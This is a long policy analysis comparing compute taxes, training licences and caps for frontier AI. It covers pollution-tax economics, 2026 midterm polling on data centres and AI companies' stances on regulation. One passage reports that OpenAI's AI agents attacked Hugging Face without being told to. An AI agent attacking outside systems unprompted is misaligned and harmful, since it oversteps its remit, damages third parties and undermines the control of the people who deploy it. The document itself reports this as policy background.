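Several things might help an AI tax. A company could not escape a federal tax by moving from California to Texas, and Newsom has said he would prefer to tax billionaires at the federal level. A data centre is also harder to move than a billionaire's legal residence, although a developer could place its next training run in another country. Supporters could present the tax as payment for a risk the companies create, which supporters of Proposition 40 could not do. Proposition 42 covers personal assets, so it would probably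 not stop California from taxing a company's chips.

However, the opponents would be much the same. Brin and Zuckerberg have large stakes in companies that train frontier models, and a tax on a handful of firms gives each firm a strong reason to spend heavily against it. Opponents could tell voters that the industry would leave and that customers would pay more, both of which are arguments that worked elsewhere.

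Opponents of a licence could also warn that companies would leave, but its supporters would not need to defend a revenue estimate. Proposition 40's opponents could use the Stanford study to argue that the state would receive less than a third of the revenue supporters had promised.

The United States has no federal referendums, so a federal tax or licence would depend on Congress. Legislators may care more about whether AI affects how people vote than about the size of a poll majority.

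### How much AI weighed on voters in November 2026

Estimates of AI's importance in the 2026 midterm elections differ widely. In an October NBC News poll, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that in NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor.

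The figures are compatible because they come from different questions. A voter can name only one issue as the most important but can call many issues major. The 56 per cent in the exit poll therefore includes everyone who took data centres seriously, including many who would have voted the same way without them. The 3 per cent leaves out people who saw data centres as part of a larger complaint about electricity bills. Neither figure measures how many people changed their vote because of data centres.

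CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. In its exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. The issue did not outweigh party loyalty for these voters, though some may have seen no conflict because several Republican candidates had also turned against data centres.

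Election results are also hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that the issue no longer distinguished candidates once both parties had adopted it. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to run such ads.

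Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) claims that the legislators most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. It rated members of Congress on a scale from sceptic to booster and found that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters. It does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so these figures do not show that supporting AI made anyone lose. Newsweek also says that two of five defeated Republican senators were boosters, but gives this as 60 per cent instead of 40. Republicans lost heavily that year, so their party may have mattered much more than their positions on AI.

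Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. In exit polls, voters' leading concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. These results give little support to the view of one investment analyst cited in the article, who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump.

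None of these results measures how many people would vote for or against a candidate over a compute tax or a training licence. People encounter data centres in their neighbourhoods, on their electricity bills and at planning meetings, but almost no one whom a training run might affect can see it happening. Legislators can therefore try to satisfy voters angry about AI by restricting data centre construction or making data centres pay for power lines, without changing the rules on frontier training.

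## What each instrument costs a developer and how it can adjust

A modest compute tax raises the cost of a very large training run, while a cap below the run's size prohibits it. A licence may cost the developer far less or far more than the tax, depending mainly on how long the developer waits for it and whether competitors wait too. In economic theory, established firms have a reason to prefer limits to taxes, but only if they receive their quotas free and the limits leave them enough to sell.

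### One large run under a tax, a licence and a cap

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in California's law. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs about 350 million chip-hours, or almost five months on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $700 million. The speed and price are round assumptions, and the total excludes salaries, data and preliminary experiments.

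A 20 per cent tax on computation would add $140 million to the cost of the run. Suppose also that the developer expects the model to earn $1 billion, after computing costs, in the year after its release. The developer would pay the tax and go ahead, because the run would stay profitable until the tax rate reached about 145 per cent. A lower rate might still persuade it to train a smaller model.

If a licence has a $1 million fee and a three-month wait, the wait may cost the developer much more than the fee. If the same profit arrives three months later, the developer loses about $24 million, at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year. If a competitor releases a similar model during the wait and the developer loses three months of profit for good, the wait costs $250 million. A delay therefore costs a developer much less when the licensing office holds up its competitors equally. The developer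 would lose another $430 million if it had already rented its 100,000 chips and could find no other use for them.

The regulator might also refuse. A 14 per cent chance of losing the $1 billion costs as much on average as the tax, and risk-averse investors would pay more than the tax to avoid that risk.

A cap of 10^26 operations would forbid the planned run at any price. If the largest legal model would earn $400 million, the cap costs the developer $600 million. The cap would cost less than the tax only if the smaller model earned more than $860 million. That could happen if every competitor obeyed the same cap, because customers would then have no better model to buy.

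These sums assume a tax on computation. Economic Forces describes a tax on the chips themselves as a form of capital taxation. A developer that already owned its chips could not reduce such a tax by cancelling a training run. The tax would discourage it from buying more chips but give it no reason to leave the existing ones idle.

### The same rules for a small developer

Under the same assumptions, a small developer planning a run of 10^24 operations would spend about $1.4 million on computing. Its costs depend heavily on whether the law exempts runs below a threshold.

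| | Large run (5 × 10^26) | Small run (10^24), no threshold | Small run, threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $700 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| Tax of 20% | $140 million | $280,000 | None |
| Licence | $1 million and three months | $1 million and three months | None |
| Cap of 10^26 | Run forbidden | No direct effect | No direct effect |

Without a threshold, the licence fee would raise the small developer's computing costs by 72 per cent and the large developer's by about 0.1 per cent. A tax would take the same share from both. Faivre and Cen add that even small firms already file taxes, so they can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team, which AI-specific rules may require.

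The threshold removes both burdens from the small developer, but its design matters to developers slightly above it. If a run that crosses 10^26 operations owes tax on all its computing, the bill jumps from zero to about $28 million at the threshold. If the tax applies only to the computing above the threshold, there is no jump, and the large developer in the example pays $111 million instead of $140 million. A licence always involves a jump, since a developer either needs permission or does not.

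The cap might even help the small developer, because competitors' training runs could legally be at most 100 times the size of its own, instead of 500 times.

### Why established firms may prefer a limit

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that polluting firms may prefer direct limits to taxes because limits can raise their profits. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997) set out the simplest version of the argument in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*. In it, many identical firms compete until none earns more than a normal return, and they can reduce pollution only by producing less. When the government makes them all produce less, the price rises above their costs.

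A small example shows where the money goes. Suppose customers will buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 40 to make, including a normal return for the firm. Competition drives the price down to 40, and customers buy 60 units. The government wants to reduce sales to 40 units. It can give existing firms quotas totaling 40 units, or charge a tax of 20 on each unit.

| | No policy | Limit of 40 with free quotas | Tax of 20 |
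|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Units sold | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Firms' extra profit | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Government revenue | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Customers' loss | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Customers lose 1,000 under either the limit or the tax. They pay 20 more for each of the 40 units they still buy, a total of 800, and lose another 200 because they go without 20 units that were worth more to them than the original price. The 800 is a scarcity rent, the extra profit from being allowed to sell something whose supply the law restricts. Quota holders keep it under the limit, and the government collects it under the tax.

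*A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) compares eight policies, including taxes, subsidies, permits and limits. All eight can reduce pollution to the same level, but they distribute the gains and losses differently. Fullerton points out that competition law normally forbids firms from agreeing to restrict output and raise prices, while a quantity limit in effect requires them to do so.

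Firms in the example would oppose the tax even though they earn no extra profit before or after it. Fullerton explains that these figures describe the industry after it has adjusted. Until then, firms sell equipment at a loss and lay off workers, who must find new jobs. An AI developer with thousands of newly bought chips would have a similar reason to fight a tax, even if the industry could eventually adapt.

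The advantage of a limit disappears if the government auctions the quotas. A firm that can make a unit for 40 and sell it for 60 will bid up to 20 for permission to make it, so if firms compete for the quotas, the auction raises the same 800 as the tax. Keohane and colleagues note that a government could also return the revenue from a tax in a way that has the same effect as free permits. Established firms should therefore care more about who receives the 800 than about whether a law is called a tax or a limit.

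Auctioned quotas and taxes still differ when demand changes. If customers want 20 more units at every price, a tax of 20 keeps the price at 60 and sales rise from 40 units to 60. A quota keeps sales at 40, and the price rises to 80. Demand for AI has been growing fast, so a tax that restrained computing this year might restrain it much less next year. In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, a comment on Buchanan and Tullock, Yohe uses research on such uncertainty to argue that economists' usual preference for taxes is not entirely well founded.

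Free quotas can also do wider economic damage. Fullerton and Metcalf (2001), in *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions*, find that policies which leave scarcity rents in private hands raise prices, reduce what wages can buy and worsen the disincentive to work that labour taxes already create. They attribute the damage to the private rents, not to the lack of revenue.

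### When the argument fails

Competition matters as much as free quotas. With no policy, a single firm facing the demand in the example would sell 30 units, charge 70 and earn 900, so a limit of 40 would not affect it. A tax of 20 would reduce its sales to 20 units and its profit to 400, while a limit of 20 units would reduce its profit only to 800. The firm would prefer the limit to the tax, and no policy to either.

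Frontier AI has several developers, but far fewer than the theory assumes. In a standard model of four identical firms, each choosing how much to sell based on what the others sell, total sales without a policy are 48 units and total profit is 576. Free quotas totaling 40 units would raise total profit to 800. A few large developers could therefore still gain from a limit, but less than the many small firms in Buchanan and Tullock's case would.

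The gain also depends on keeping newcomers out. Keohane and colleagues explain that new firms would otherwise enter until the extra profit was gone. Some laws discourage entry by setting stricter standards for new sources of pollution than for old ones, which also makes it harder for existing firms to expand. A firm that plans to grow may therefore oppose a limit that competitors without such plans support.

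A very tight limit can leave developers with little income. The industry in the example would earn 900 under a limit of 30 units, but only 500 under a limit of 10 and nothing under a total ban. Real developers have to pay their loans and data-centre contracts however little the law lets them sell, so they would start losing money well before the limit reached zero. This is why a ban or a cap on a developer's main product can be worse for it than a tax, even though firms prefer limits in theory.

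A cap on the size of each training run does not create scarcity rents in the same way, because every developer may train a model up to the limit and sell as much use of it as customers want. The main exception is a model that already exceeds the cap, which would be shielded from competition if its developer could keep selling it while nobody else could train one as large. An industry-wide quota divided according to past compute use would similarly favour the biggest users.

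Keohane and colleagues mention that if permits are divided by past use, firms may pollute more beforehand to qualify for a larger share. Developers might likewise rush to train large models before a cap or quota took effect.

American pollution policy fits much of this theory. Keohane and colleagues describe private industry's opposition to pollution taxes as virtually unanimous. The government has mostly given tradable permits away. In its programme for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, it auctioned less than 3 per cent of the permits. Large producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, wanted free permits and opposed an auction.

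Companies in the same industry can have different interests, as a dispute over American airports shows. The government had restricted peak-hour take-offs and landings at four busy airports since 1968, and in 1986 it planned to let airlines keep and trade their existing slots. At congressional hearings, large airlines that held most of the slots supported the plan, while smaller airlines that wanted to expand called for an auction or a lottery for many of them. A start-up that wants to train frontier models might prefer auctioned quotas for the same reason.

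The evidence that firms seek regulation to increase their profits is weaker. One study found that American limits on cotton dust in workplaces raised the share prices of cotton producers, but a more comprehensive one reached the opposite conclusion. Another study found that members of Congress with a paper producer in their district voted against water-pollution rules whether or not the firm would have gained on its competitors. Keohane and colleagues found almost no direct tests of which instruments firms lobby for, although they were writing in 1997.

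### Passing the cost to users

The incidence of a tax, or who bears its cost after prices adjust, can differ from what the law intends. In the competitive example, a tax of 20 raises the price by 20, so customers pay all of it. The single seller raises its price only from 70 to 80, so it bears half of the tax on each unit it still sells.

That reasoning suits a token tax, because the developer owes more each time someone uses the model. In Irwin and colleagues' example, a 10 per cent tax on a dollar's worth of tokens costs the AI company 10 cents. They do not estimate how much of that customers would pay, and list the question among those that still need economic modelling.

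A tax on training is different because the developer has already paid it when the model goes on sale. The price that earns the most from customers is the same whether the run cost $700 million or $840 million, so users may see no immediate increase in their bills. But they might get fewer models or wait longer for them, and pay higher prices later if some developers drop out. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, a warning about higher prices reduced support for a tax on power plants, but that warning is less certain to apply to a tax on training.

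The developer may also pass some of the cost back to whoever owns the chips. If the supply of chips is fixed in the short run and developers will pay no more than $2 an hour, a 20 per cent tax would force owners to lower their price to about $1.67. The developer would still pay $2 an hour, including the tax. That would protect developers that rent their chips, but not those that own them.

All of this is theory, because nobody has measured who would pay a tax on training.

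### Staying below a threshold

A developer can avoid a training tax or licence by keeping its run below the threshold. The policy works as intended if developers do this by training less capable models, but the risk remains if they get the same capability from less computing. The developer in the example would need to become five times as efficient to train its model with 10^26 operations.

A developer might also train several smaller models separately and have them work together. These models would be harder to classify than the split training runs that the FRONTIER Act would count as one. However, nobody has shown that smaller models working together could match a single frontier model at the same total cost.

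Keohane and colleagues cite studies finding that stricter pollution standards for new sources led American firms to keep older plants open for longer. This could make pollution worse, since the older plants were dirtier. Requiring a licence only for new models could similarly encourage developers to keep selling and modifying old ones. It is unclear whether that would increase the danger, because an older model may be less capable but have weaker safeguards.

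Fixed thresholds also become easier to avoid as training becomes more efficient. A regulator could lower the threshold in response, but it would then cover smaller developers that the original law was meant to exempt.

### Moving abroad

Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water may lead AI companies to move their computing to the country with the lowest taxes, but they do not measure how likely this is. The developer in the example could save up to $140 million by moving its run to a country without the tax, but would have to find enough chips, power and data-centre space there. Escaping the cap would be worth $600 million to the same developer, so a strict limit could create a stronger reason to leave than a modest tax.

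Evidence that companies move profits is stronger than evidence that they move computing. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational digital companies already transfer software and other intangible property to affiliates in low-tax countries, and they expect AI companies to do the same. These transfers reduce a company's tax on profits without moving any chips. A tax on computation would be harder to avoid this way because it applies where the chips run.

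To address relocation, Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens where customers use them, regardless of where the model is hosted. A government could apply the same principle to training by banning the sale of models trained abroad without a licence or above the cap. It would then have to verify how much computing a foreign run had used. A developer could also give up that country's customers, which would be costly in the United States but less so in a small market.

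A token tax has its own gap, because people can run some models on their own hardware. Irwin and colleagues list these self-hosted models as an unsolved problem. Their plan relies on cloud companies to check how many tokens a developer has sold, but no cloud company is involved when someone runs a model at home.

### Spending less on training and more on use

A tax on training alone gives developers a reason to train smaller models and run them for longer on each question. Developers have been doing this since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so the shift is technically possible. But they did it without a tax, because it improved results, and there is no evidence of how much further a tax would push them.

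The shift would suit some models better than others. A developer pays for training once but pays for the extra computing every time someone asks a question. If longer answers cost an extra cent each, using them to replace $100 million of training saves money only until users have asked 10 billion questions. A popular chatbot might reach that number quickly, while a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research might never reach it. A training tax could therefore have the least effect on internal systems, which the public cannot see.

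Tax officials would also have to distinguish training from use. According to Irwin and colleagues, large cloud companies already collect data on the type of work customers submit. These data would help in ordinary cases, but in some kinds of training a model writes enormous numbers of answers for software to score. Most of that computation resembles answering customers, and a developer would have a financial reason to label it as use.

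A tax on tokens would create the opposite incentive, encouraging developers to spend more on training if that allowed a model to answer in fewer words. They could also change how they divide text into tokens, so that the same answer uses fewer of them. Irwin and colleagues accept this as a way to save energy, and propose different tax rates for different families of models. Companies could then lobby over how those rates are set and updated.

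A charge on all computing, whether for training or use, would remove the reason to relabel one as the other, but it would also apply to the business uses that Korinek and Lockwood want to spare. Irwin and colleagues rate a tax on computation as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one, but these ratings are their own judgement.

### Why a tax fits pollution better than frontier risk

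Pollution taxes work best when every extra unit does about the same harm. A thousand cars on a busy road pollute roughly a thousand times as much as one car, so charging each driver the same amount makes sense. *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes*, a *Vanderbilt Law Review* article, argues that a uniform corrective tax is easy to design only on that assumption and that academics are too enthusiastic about such taxes.

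The harm from frontier training probably does not grow in this way. The first company to train a model with a dangerous new ability may create most of the additional risk, while a company that trains a similar model a year later adds much less. If five companies each did the 5 × 10^26 run in the example, a 20 per cent tax would charge each of them $140 million. The first company would pay too little for the harm, and the others might pay too much.

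A government could instead tax a training run only on the computing it uses beyond the previous record. If the record were 5 × 10^26 operations, a company planning a run of 10^27 would pay tax on half its computing, and a later run of the same size would be exempt. Every company would then have a reason to let a competitor go first, which would help slow the frontier. But officials would need to know the size of every large run in the world, and a company could still make a dangerous advance through a better method without setting a record.

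The objection also depends on which danger is the main concern. If the fear is that a developer will lose control of an unprecedented system, the first run deserves the most attention. But if the fear is that criminals will misuse AI, a later developer with poor security may do more harm than a careful pioneer. Neither harm is closely tied to the number of operations, so officials would probably have to examine the developer and the model, as a licence allows, instead of relying on a price.

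The right tax rate would be very hard to find even if only the first run mattered. A tax of $140 million matches the expected harm if the run has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 would want a tax of $10 billion, which would work as a ban because it is far more than the run is worth to the developer.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) reach a similar conclusion using an economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They find that corrective taxes do not achieve the best outcome, because people hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs restricted testing, then use the test results to approve or withdraw it. Such approval would come too late if training itself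 were dangerous.

Taxing AI also differs from taxing pollution in its timing. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* asks when anyone would pay a tax on dangerous AI, and who would enforce payment once such a system existed. A compute tax partly avoids this problem because the developer can pay during training, before the model is finished.

A tax is easier to justify when officials can observe the harm and respond in time, which may be possible with falling wages. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. They extend an economic model of automation and find that a fixed tax designed for a world in which AI replaces workers causes large losses if AI makes workers more productive instead. The reverse mistake also causes losses. Of the policies they compare, only the adaptive one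 improves welfare in both worlds.

Choi and Connell would implement this with a national sales tax on AI use, and an independent body would adjust the rate according to wages or AI-related unemployment. They argue that people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up should both accept the rule in advance, since neither side can be sure how AI will affect jobs. Given the same uncertainty, a developer might also accept the rule, because it would receive help if its products proved good for workers.

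However, the rule would not restrain a dangerous training run, because it taxes AI use instead of training. If wages were rising when a company trained an unsafe model, the government would be subsidising AI. Officials can correct the rate after a bad year for wages, but they might not get the chance after a catastrophe.

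## What AI companies, their staff and researchers have backed or opposed

No leading AI company is known to have backed a tax on training compute. Several have backed legally binding safety rules, and their executives have suggested taxing AI sales or sharing AI wealth. None has supported a ban on training more powerful models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published far more detailed proposals than its competitors, whose views often have to be inferred from short statements or actions.

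| Company | Safety rules and licences | Slowing or stopping | Taxes and shared ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory testing and a government power to block models | Waiting periods, but no general pause | Open to taxes on AI use if job losses are extreme |
| OpenAI | Licensing in 2023, mandatory national rules in 2026 | Agrees that progress should slow | Some public ownership |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Head of its AI laboratory supports slower progress | No known position |
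| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024 | Chief executive sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown | No known company position |
| xAI | Founder supported SB 1047 | Founder supports slower progress but expects research to continue | Founder wants federal income payments |
| Nvidia | Opposes Anthropic on chip exports to China | No known position | No known position |

### From licensing to transparency laws

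In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. No other head of a leading developer had endorsed licensing so clearly. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

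AI companies disagreed over SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained many of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said California should probably pass it. The bill would not have required a licence to train models, so the companies that opposed it would presumably have opposed a state licence too.

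Anthropic then supported milder laws. Its chief executive, Amodei, says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. Transparency, he says, would produce the evidence for better laws. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but a company that simply wanted light regulation could also have made it.

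### Testing and the power to block a model

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence now existed, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a model could do in cyberattacks. He proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft, with outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

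Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most of the industry. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply only to a developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also wants the government to review the thresholds every year and eventually replace compute with a measure of what models can do.

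Under the second condition, a new company with no sales could spend $700 million on the training run of 5 × 10^26 operations described earlier and remain exempt if its whole research budget stayed under $1 billion. This helps start-ups, but the danger of a training run does not depend on whether its developer has customers.

In November 2026 Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile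 opinion piece, reports that the law would let the government block training and internal use as well as release.

If Hot Air describes the proposal correctly, it is close to a training licence, except that a developer could proceed unless officials objected, without waiting for approval. Under such a veto, a slow or understaffed regulator might let a dangerous run through, whereas under a licence it would delay training.

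### Speed limits instead of a pause

The most unusual part of the November plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

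Unlike a compute cap or a moratorium on training, such a wait would let a company train and sell a model of any size, but the company would have to study the model before using it to build the next one. If a company produced a frontier model every six months and all its research depended on having the newest one, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months. The delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

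Amodei calls a pause on AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In June the company had said the world should have the option of a temporary pause (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The two positions are compatible, since supporting the option of a pause doesn't require supporting a pause now.

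Other companies supported the general idea more than the details. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being told to. It proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with other governments. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to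 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Musk's addition puts him closer to supporting a licence for release than any limit on training, because he expects research to continue but would hold back products.

That same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with an industry-wide slowdown and said Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for frontier training, disagrees with Amodei on other issues. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have been on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. Amodei wants tight controls on chip exports, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

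All six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, signing it is weak evidence of which laws a company would accept, since a company could sign it either as a first step toward binding rules or as a substitute for them.

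### Taxing AI use and sharing AI wealth

In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own, according to *UBI*, a blog post on the interview (manton, 2025). Yang's *Tax the Bots* gives the rate as 3 per cent of revenue. The tax was meant to help people who lose their jobs to AI.

Such a tax would have little effect on training. The developer in the earlier example spends $700 million on computing and expects to earn $1 billion on top of that, so its sales would be $1.7 billion. A 3 per cent tax on those sales would cost $51 million, compared with $140 million for a 20 per cent tax on the training run. The developer would owe the $51 million only after customers had paid. A laboratory that kept a dangerous model for its own research would owe nothing.

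Anthropic has been more cautious than its chief executive. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) says that taxes on tokens and compute "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce Anthropic's revenue and profits, but adds that the ideas it lists are not necessarily the company's positions. Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) lists taxes on AI use, "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue", among possible sources of funding for a future in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks, but the company is not yet ready to advocate any of them. The American unemployment rate was 4.3 per cent at the time, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026).

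The framework lists compute as one way to measure use, and the money would go to people without work. Listing it does not amount to backing a tax on training. For slowing AI down, the framework instead discusses regulations and incentives that manage how fast firms replace workers. Anthropic would support these if unemployment reached about 10 per cent, provided they applied to every firm.

OpenAI has talked about ownership more than taxation. In April 2026 it proposed that the government take some ownership in AI companies and other firms that use AI, according to a New York Times column reproduced on TaxProf Blog. The law professors behind Senator Sanders's stock-transfer bill write in LPE Project that after Sanders introduced it in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman met him and agreed in principle to some public ownership, but not to the 50 per cent Sanders wanted. Altman and President Trump then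 indicated they were working on a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI was reportedly considering a 5 per cent stake for the government, according to TaxProf Blog's *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*.

The professors object that a private bargain with the president could leave the public without a vote in the company, and that a later administration could undo it. They also think a law might suit the companies better, because it would protect them from surprises like the executive branch's orders that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model abruptly earlier in 2026. Their bill would, however, still take half the companies' stock.

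A gift of shares also has a commercial advantage for OpenAI over a token tax, because it dilutes existing shareholders but does not raise the price of using a model. According to the New York Times column, Altman said in June that customers' complaints about the cost of AI were "a huge issue". A token tax could make those complaints worse.

Some people outside the frontier companies are keener on taxing AI use. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants a tax on tokens and robots, and DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg said his company would pay a 10 per cent tax on its AI use, according to Fortune (2026). In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg proposes collecting the money first and deciding later how to spend it. Representative Casar has a bill for a token tax based on both tokens and AI revenue, so that companies could not avoid the tax by redefining a token, according to a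 *NY Times* extract on TaxProf Blog. This tax would also reach training only indirectly.

Reason Foundation writes that Musk and Zuckerberg have at times imagined a compute tax that funds a basic income. In the post it quotes from Musk, he calls for the federal government to send people cheques but does not mention a tax. The post is therefore better evidence that he likes the payments than that he would accept the tax.

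### The think tanks' case against a compute tax

The most organised opposition to compute taxes has come from think tanks. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* makes four arguments.

ITIF first argues that a tax would slow productivity. Official projections put American productivity growth at 1.4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with more than 3 per cent in many years of the 1960s, and ITIF expects AI to help close the gap. It adds that small firms could least afford the higher costs. This is a good objection to taxing every use of AI, but it applies less to a tax on the few training runs above 10^26 operations. Such a tax would not affect existing models, though it would delay any benefits from the next ones.

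ITIF also expects investment to go abroad. It says AI firms are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico because of American opposition to data centres, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. Of ITIF's arguments, this one concerns frontier training most directly, but it counts at least as strongly against a strict cap. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, also warned in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxed AI "goes elsewhere".

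ITIF's other two arguments are about revenue and jobs. It calculates that labour's share of national income, now about 57 per cent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. That share has fallen by about 0.1 per cent a year over the past 73 years. ITIF also estimates that no more than about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation, and expects cheaper goods to create demand for new workers. It favours spending on training and unemployment insurance instead.

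These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already destroyed the tax base. They are a weaker guide to the future, because supporters of an AI tax expect a break with the past 73 years. Revenue could also keep rising and still fall short of the cost of supporting many more people without work. Neither argument applies to a tax meant to prevent a catastrophe, which could be justified even if AI created jobs.

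Reason Foundation's article compares a compute tax to a cigarette tax. Governments tax smoking to reduce it, but Reason Foundation thinks less computing would mean fewer medical advances, translations and solutions to engineering problems. Its author accepts that AI may one day require different taxes, but would first consider consumption taxes, including on AI services sold to final users, or changes to how profits are taxed. The article assumes that a compute tax would probably be charged per token, so most of its examples concern finished models.

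The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours broad taxes at low rates, argued in Fortune (2026) that a tax on tokens or compute would reverse a historical trend towards broader taxes. It said early American governments taxed particular goods because money was easy to collect at ports and distilleries, and that better technology later let them tax income and consumption generally.

Ramzanali replies that the tax system already favors AI, since existing tax preferences help pay for the boom. If so, removing those preferences would be a smaller step than a new tax and would answer part of the think tanks' objection. Neither side discusses whether a government that had decided to restrain frontier training should tax it or require permits.

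### Employees, start-ups and open models

Employees have sometimes supported rules that their companies opposed. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to approve SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The signatories were self-selected, and those companies employ a few hundred thousand people, so the letter doesn't show how common support was among staff.

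Staff concern had grown by 2026. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 came two months before Amodei's essay, which links to the campaign's website and uses the same phrase. Individual employees have gone further, such as the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar ban. Employees may know more than the public about how companies build these models, and many own shares that would lose value under a ban. Their support for strict rules is therefore more informative than a similar answer in an opinion poll. However, people who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to write letters.

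The investment firm Y Combinator organised a letter against SB 1047 that about 140 start-ups signed. The bill would have covered few of them directly, but they worried that its rules would affect them through the large models they built on, or that lawmakers would later lower the threshold.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, raised the same concern in November 2026. He said that if rules apply only to laboratories with large legal teams, those laboratories will write the rules and "close the club behind them", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. He also objected that Amodei said much about making AI trustworthy without addressing how to make the regulator trustworthy.

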